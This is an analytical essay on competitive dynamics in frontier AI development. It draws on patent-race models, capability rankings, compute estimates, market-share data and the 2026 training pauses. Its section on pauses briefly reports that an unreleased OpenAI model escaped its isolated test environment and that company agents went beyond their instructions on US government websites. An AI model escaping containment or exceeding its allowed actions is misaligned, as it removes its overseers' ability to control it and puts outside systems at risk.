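More openness would have a different effect on a race in which followers can quit. In the 1983 step race, the sooner firms see each other's progress, the smaller the lead needed to drive the follower out. The same evaluator who helps two companies trust each other could therefore also show the trailing company that it has lost.

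How much rivals would learn depends on what the companies report. Kaplan warns that a developer would lose almost nothing by making its pretraining loss look worse, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. This is because customers do not pay for low loss. To look weaker on a broad index of capabilities, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor has a better chance of catching a lie.

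### Who has been ahead

Anthropic's capability index gives a rough history of the lead between OpenAI and Anthropic, which changed hands at least three times between June 2024 and November 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, passing OpenAI's GPT-4o at 127. OpenAI retook the lead in late 2024 with o1, at 142.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close in February 2025 with 140.5, but o3 then extended OpenAI's lead with 149. By November 2026 Anthropic was ahead again, with 179.4 for its best released model against 176.4 for OpenAI's.

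Small differences in the comparison mean little because the two companies' models ran with different settings. The comparison also leaves out Google. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, from early in the year, described Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as "effectively tied". Like the comparison, it shows that OpenAI had earlier fallen behind Anthropic and regained the lead with o3.

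A follower can top a ranking of released models while its internal work is still behind the leader's. Suppose company A's internal work is always one month ahead of B's, and capability rises by one point a month. Each company releases its best model every four months, and B's releases fall halfway between A's. If A releases a model that scores 10, B follows two months later with 11, then A releases a 14 and B a 15. First place changes hands every two months, although A always keeps its internal lead. If A were three months ahead, B would never reach first place. So a change of rank shows only that the gap is shorter than the time between the two releases.

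The shift from OpenAI to Anthropic looks like more than this. Anthropic's released models gained 10.5 points in the eight months to February 2025. At that pace, the 8.5 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 represent more than six months of progress, or more than four after subtracting the two months between their releases. By September 2026, Anthropic had released a model that scored slightly higher than the one OpenAI was offering in November. Different test settings may explain some of the change, but Anthropic seems to have gone from several months behind OpenAI to at least level with it in about a year and a half.

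Whether it also became the favourite is harder to say, because that depends on its future pace as well as its present position. FutureSearch ranked five companies on model quality, data, computing power, talent and the automation of research. Google ranked first on average, but the author picked Anthropic to lead at the end of 2026 because he gave more weight to talent and automation. The same rankings can therefore support two different favourites, so a rival can hardly be certain that it will stay behind.

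### How a follower catches up

A new technique can move a developer forward suddenly. OpenAI's o1 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, 0.904, but scored 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index because OpenAI added much more reinforcement learning. Nobody could have predicted this jump from the company's pretraining record.

OpenAI's advantage did not last long. Within about half a year of o1's first release, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 7.6 points higher than its predecessor without any reduction in loss. The public does not know how much Anthropic learned from OpenAI and how much it had already worked out itself. Still, the release of o1 showed every rival that the approach worked, which made it less risky for them to try.

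A follower can learn the leader's methods from published papers and from staff who change employers. It can then overtake the leader, because it adds the leader's ideas to its own. Suppose the two companies share five useful ideas, and the leader has five more of its own and the follower three. If the follower learns all the leader's ideas, it has 13 and the leader has 10. Staff may also know which experiments failed, which companies seldom publish. FutureSearch calls the loss of researchers OpenAI's most underappreciated risk and says Anthropic has the lowest turnover.

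These ideas do not reach everyone, however. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had made. If they are right, a few companies can keep methods to themselves long enough to affect the race, and a follower cannot always make up for lacking them with a larger training run.

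A follower can also train its model on answers from a rival's model, which is called distillation. The follower can copy only models it can use, so distillation alone leaves it behind by at least the lag between the rival's internal and public models, plus the time it takes to train its own model.

A follower could get the leader's best unreleased model at once by stealing its weights, the numbers that the model consists of. The follower would still need chips to run it, and would not get the data and training methods behind the next model unless it stole those too. On 30 November, 机器之心 reports, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into securing its weights and into alignment research. Six weeks is about half of Anthropic's apparent lead over OpenAI.

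### What holds followers back

Chinese developers have used several of these routes and remain behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the American lead at three to six months and shows it growing to nine. He says Chinese companies had stayed close by using smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China, and the outputs of American models. In November 2026, the US government and American AI companies moved to cut off all three. His figures are a commentator's estimate and do not cover unreleased models on either side.

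The shortage of chips inside China is severe. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to count the cooling units on Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, then estimated how much power its buildings could use and, from that, how many chips they hold. They arrived at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Huawei's, and they expect Huawei's site to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. Huawei can't easily make up the difference. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that it will produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia.

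Comparing single sites leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts these at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times the capacity of the Huawei site and nearly that of Colossus 2. If the new restrictions hold, Chinese developers will lose far more capacity than another site like Huawei's could replace.

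One large training run may now be within a follower's reach. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If a developer kept the chips at the Huawei site working at 40% of that speed, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less. Colossus 2 could do the same in two and a half days. The follower's greater difficulty is that it can run far fewer experiments to find out which methods are worth using. A leading company's methods are therefore especially valuable to a rival with few chips, because each one it learns about saves it experiments it lacks the computing power to run.

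## Whether a lagging AI developer would drop out

A developer that knows it is behind has no reason to quit unless it expects to lose money by staying. Epsilon-preemption therefore requires that most of the gains go to whoever succeeds first and that the race cost too much for two developers to both expect a profit. Advanced AI might meet the first condition but not the second.

### A very large prize

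Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a single prize, then argue against it. They define AGI as AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. On the single-prize view, whoever controlled AGI could automate most labour, including AI research, and each improvement would speed up the next. The first developer would soon gain a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination, and coming second would be worth nothing.

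Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first AGI would bring such dominance. They point out that without it, the losers could eventually catch up. Even a very large lead in capability might be brief. If the follower is three months behind, the leader has three months to turn its advantage into lasting control.

A very large prize can also keep the follower in the race. In the numerical example for the 1983 proof, a follower that starts 0.1 late quits if the prize is 10 but stays if it is above 17.5. If the prize is above about 41, the follower stays however late it starts, because even a small chance of winning covers its costs. Rapid acceleration increases the prize needed to keep the follower in. If the hazard rate after the groundwork were 20 instead of 2, the follower that starts 0.1 late would need a prize of about 84. In a race without chance, such as Osborne's, no prize would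 be large enough. Predicting whether a follower will drop out therefore requires knowing its chance of winning as well as the size of the prize.

### A market with several earners

AI developers currently earn money without having won a final prize. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured how long models keep their place in the market, using weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. The typical frontier model lost half of its revenue share within 12 weeks of its launch period and three-quarters within 20 weeks. After a year, it had about 4% of its original share left.

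Newer models from rivals took about four-fifths of the lost share. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, had more than 80% of paid revenue on the platform in early 2025 and lost three-quarters of that within four weeks, after Anthropic released its successor and rivals released comparable models. New rival models that were as good as a leading model or better typically came out more than once every two weeks.

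A developer's overall position lasts longer, because it carries data, methods and infrastructure into its next model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a release puts a developer ahead of the other leading developers, its lead in capability shrinks by 40–50% over a year. But by their formula, a developer that stopped releasing models would lose almost 90% of its market share within a year.

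These figures suggest that a developer can make money in second place, but only if it stays in the race. This weakens the follower's reason to quit, as the second prizes discussed earlier do. But only three developers had more than 5% of paid revenue on the platform in the spring of 2026. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a frontier model has to reach annual revenue of roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion within a month of launch to repay the cost of its training run. The market may therefore have room for about three developers, and a fourth could be in much the same position as the follower in the 1983 model.

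Even the leading developers may not be covering their costs yet. Zhang and colleagues estimate that in 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earned enough to offset the declining value of its models, although OpenAI might have without the cost of serving users who don't pay. The estimate assumes that a developer's know-how loses value at least as fast as the upper end of the range they measured. One year of losses also doesn't show that the whole race is unprofitable, since both companies' revenue is growing fast.

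The marketplace data probably overstate how quickly some customers switch. OpenRouter's users can change models by editing one line of code, while large companies with negotiated contracts switch more slowly. The data also leave out the developers' own consumer products.

### When the cost of continuing is a shared risk

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, leaves out the single prize and research costs of a patent race. Two firms start level and advance at the same speed. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Their only reason to stop is the shared risk of disaster, which lasts until both have stopped.

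In one of their examples, a firm with technology x and a rival with technology y earns profits in proportion to

e^(βx) × e^(γx) / (e^(γx) + e^(γy)).

The second factor is the firm's market share, s. Progress raises the firm's profits at a proportional rate of β + γ(1 − s), so a firm with a smaller share gains proportionally more. If β is 0.3 and γ is 1, the rate is 0.8 for two firms that are level. With a gap of one unit, the rate is 0.57 for the firm ahead, which has 73% of the market, and 1.03 for the firm behind.

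A firm weighs this rate against the hazard rate of disaster. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.2e^(0.4t), where t is the level of the technology. Neither firm goes beyond t = 3.5 or so in any equilibrium, which is where the hazard rate reaches 0.8. At least one firm always gets to t = 1.9, where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they did, so that γ was 0, they would stop at t = 1.0.

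Several features of this model remove the motive to quit. Research is free, so a firm never loses money by continuing, and it can profit without being first. Stopping also doesn't protect a firm from disaster while its rival continues. One firm may still choose to stop first, because its rival then faces a weaker competitor, has less reason to continue, and stops sooner. But the model doesn't cover firms that start late, since a firm falls behind only by stopping.

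Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a laggard may become discouraged when small differences in technology decide the whole market. But by their formula, the leader is the one that loses its incentive in that case, because it already has nearly all the market.

Whether a follower has more reason to continue also depends on whether progress requires spending money or taking risks. Falling behind can make a developer less willing to spend money but more willing to take risks. In the demand model that Zhang and colleagues estimate, a rival's progress lets a developer increase its profits by a larger percentage but a smaller dollar amount. Suppose a developer earns $40 million and could raise that by 10%, or $4 million. After a rival's release, it earns $20 million and could raise that by 15%, or $3 million. An improvement costing $3.5 million would be worthwhile before the release but not afterwards.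 If the improvement instead carried a 12% risk of losing everything, the developer would refuse that risk before the release and accept it afterwards.

### When news of a stop arrives late

A firm that stops first relies on its rival to notice and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a random delay before the rival finds out. In their simplest example, profits are exp(αx − βy), the hazard rate of disaster is a constant λ, and the discount rate is r. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium when the average delay is longer than

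(λ − α + β) / (rα).

If α is 0.5, β is 0.25, λ is 1 a year and r is 10%, the delay would have to average more than 15 years. The required delay can be much shorter if the risk of disaster is lower and the firms are less patient; it is one year if λ is 0.55 and r is 60%. When news takes less time than this to arrive, both firms always stop eventually, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so they may go past the safe point by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

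Faster news of a rival's stopping can make matters worse if the firms don't trust each other. Suppose, with the first set of numbers, that each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. If the news takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, an equilibrium exists in which both firms, if willing to stop, do so immediately. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they never stop, because each would rather keep racing until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile again. On these made-up numbers, an outside evaluator that took a year on average to reveal a stop could do more harm than one that took three years.

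### Laggards that take more risk

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states competing to build superintelligence, one ahead of the other. Each can race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its work safe. Pausing slows a state down, but it can still win. In one case, the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. If the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%.

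Let a safe win be worth 1 and a safe loss 0. In their model, the outcome then depends on how bad the states consider a catastrophe to be:

| Cost of a catastrophe | Frontrunner | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Races | Races |
| 1.4 to 3.6 | Pauses | Races |
| Above 3.6 | Pauses | Pauses |

In the middle row, the frontrunner can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard has little to lose. This is the reverse of epsilon-preemption. Roussel and colleagues call the top row "preemption", although no state quits there. No state can drop out in their model, because racing costs no money and a state that pauses stays in the competition.

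*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some support to the idea that laggards take more risk, but less than its title suggests. In the experiment, pairs of people recruited online played companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and also paid more. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, and the player in front at the end won 100 points. A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose all their earnings, and the chance of this rose with the share of their choices that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

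Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for the hypotheses they registered in advance. Players with a maximum risk of 90% made unsafe choices about as often as those with a maximum of 60% (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations), and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. Players did choose the unsafe option more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, when the maximum was 10%.

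The authors then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players copied their opponents. If a player had chosen safely in the previous round, their odds of now choosing unsafely were about 1.8 times as high when their opponent had chosen unsafely in that round. Race position had a weaker effect. If both players had chosen safely in the previous round, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when players' first choices were left out (p = 0.11).

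The effect also seems to reverse when only the player had chosen unsafely in the previous round. In that case, players who were further ahead made slightly more unsafe choices. The experiment is therefore better evidence that players copy their rivals' risk-taking than that falling behind makes them take risks. As in the model of Roussel and colleagues, players could not quit to save money.

### Pauses, exits and new entrants

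The most visible halts in 2026 were by OpenAI, a leading developer. It stopped training its newest models in July, after disclosing a cyberattack on the AI start-up Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that an unreleased model had escaped its isolated test environment and that the company was moving resources to safety. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company paused again in September while reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it had more safeguards and expected to pause again in future.

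These pauses differ from exit in the 1983 model, where a firm leaves for good because it expects to lose money. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation that August to a caution flag in motor racing, when all drivers slow down and none may overtake. He noted that AI developers had no such formal agreement. A developer that pauses alone therefore gives its rivals time to catch up.

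Some lagging developers have stopped for good. In 2024, Inflection AI, Adept and Character.AI gave up or cut back on building their own large general models after Microsoft, Amazon and Google, respectively, hired their founders. Adept said that continuing would have meant spending much of its time raising money. These companies were far behind the leaders and much poorer, so their exits fit a model in which a large gap drives followers out, but they are not evidence that a small gap would do the same.

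Meanwhile, investors have put billions of dollars into developers that are starting years behind. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts when six of them will first have a frontier model, which usually means one of the top five on a recognised index:

| Developer | Founded | Raised so far | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | About $8 billion | April 2031 |
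| Reflection AI | March 2024 | About $4.6 billion | October 2031 |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | Over $2 billion | January 2032 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Late 2025 | $1.1 billion | October 2036 |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | First round still open | January 2038 |
| AMI Labs | Late 2025 | About $1 billion | June 2039 |

The forecasts are very uncertain, and the one for Safe Superintelligence ranges from November 2027 to July 2039. Still, the first models from two of these companies were well short of the frontier. Thinking Machines' Inkling came thirteenth on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 30 when fifth place required 54.

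In the 1983 model, none of these companies would have entered. FutureSearch concludes that their investors do not expect self-improving AI to make the leaders impossible to catch. Some of the companies also differ from the leaders in their methods or goals. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence are betting that today's methods will not lead to human-level AI, in which case the present leaders' experience may be worth little. Thinking Machines could succeed as a business without ever reaching the frontier. Entry on this scale shows that investors think a company can profit without leading, though they could be wrong.

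A new entrant may also find it cheap to leave. Reflection rents its computing power for $150 million a month under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. If it spent all of the $4.6 billion it has raised on computing at that rate, the money would last about two and a half years. Its investors can therefore wait to see how the race develops before committing more.

The fall in AI share prices in autumn 2026 could make such investors more cautious by making new capital more expensive and lowering what they expect the winner to earn. Small changes could matter if two level firms would only just expect a profit. In the numerical example, both expect a profit when the prize is 16 and research costs 6 per unit of time. If costs rose by 10%, or the prize fell by 10%, both would expect a loss, and a tiny lead would be enough to drive the follower out. The fall in share prices is unlikely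 to affect all developers' budgets equally. Google can pay for research from the profits of its other businesses, while a start-up has to return to its investors. Start-ups that raised money before the fall, such as Safe Superintelligence, in which Nvidia invested $5 billion in July, have more time before they need to do so.

### Why states may continue when firms would not

A firm that quits a patent race loses only the chance of winning, but a state that quits may also be harmed if its rival wins. Suppose the prize in the numerical example is still 10 and the follower is still 0.1 behind, but losing also does the follower harm worth 10. If it quits, it is certain to suffer that harm once the leader succeeds. If it stays, it has a 41% chance of winning the prize and avoiding the harm, which is worth 8.2. Staying costs 7.2, so a state would stay in a race that a firm would quit.

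Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the same motive with a table of payoffs that they attribute to supporters of racing. If its rival races, a state gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. If its rival holds back, the state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this table because it leaves out much of the risk that racing creates, including the risk to the winner. Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for states that consider a catastrophe bad enough, but in their model these states pause to work more safely without giving up on winning.

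Statements by governments and companies also point to different motives. The day after OpenAI announced its September pause, Condon reported that President Trump had agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers but did not intend to slow American development. Trump said that others wanted to stop it "because we're leading China by a lot". China has not given up either. Roussel and colleagues cite a plan by China's Alibaba to invest more than $53 billion toward superintelligence.

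A state can also keep a lagging developer in the race after private investors would have left. The British government's Sovereign AI fund, for example, has invested in Ineffable Intelligence. A state that cannot catch up through research can try to hold the leader back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that governments that believe AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage have an incentive to go to war to stop a rival from getting it.
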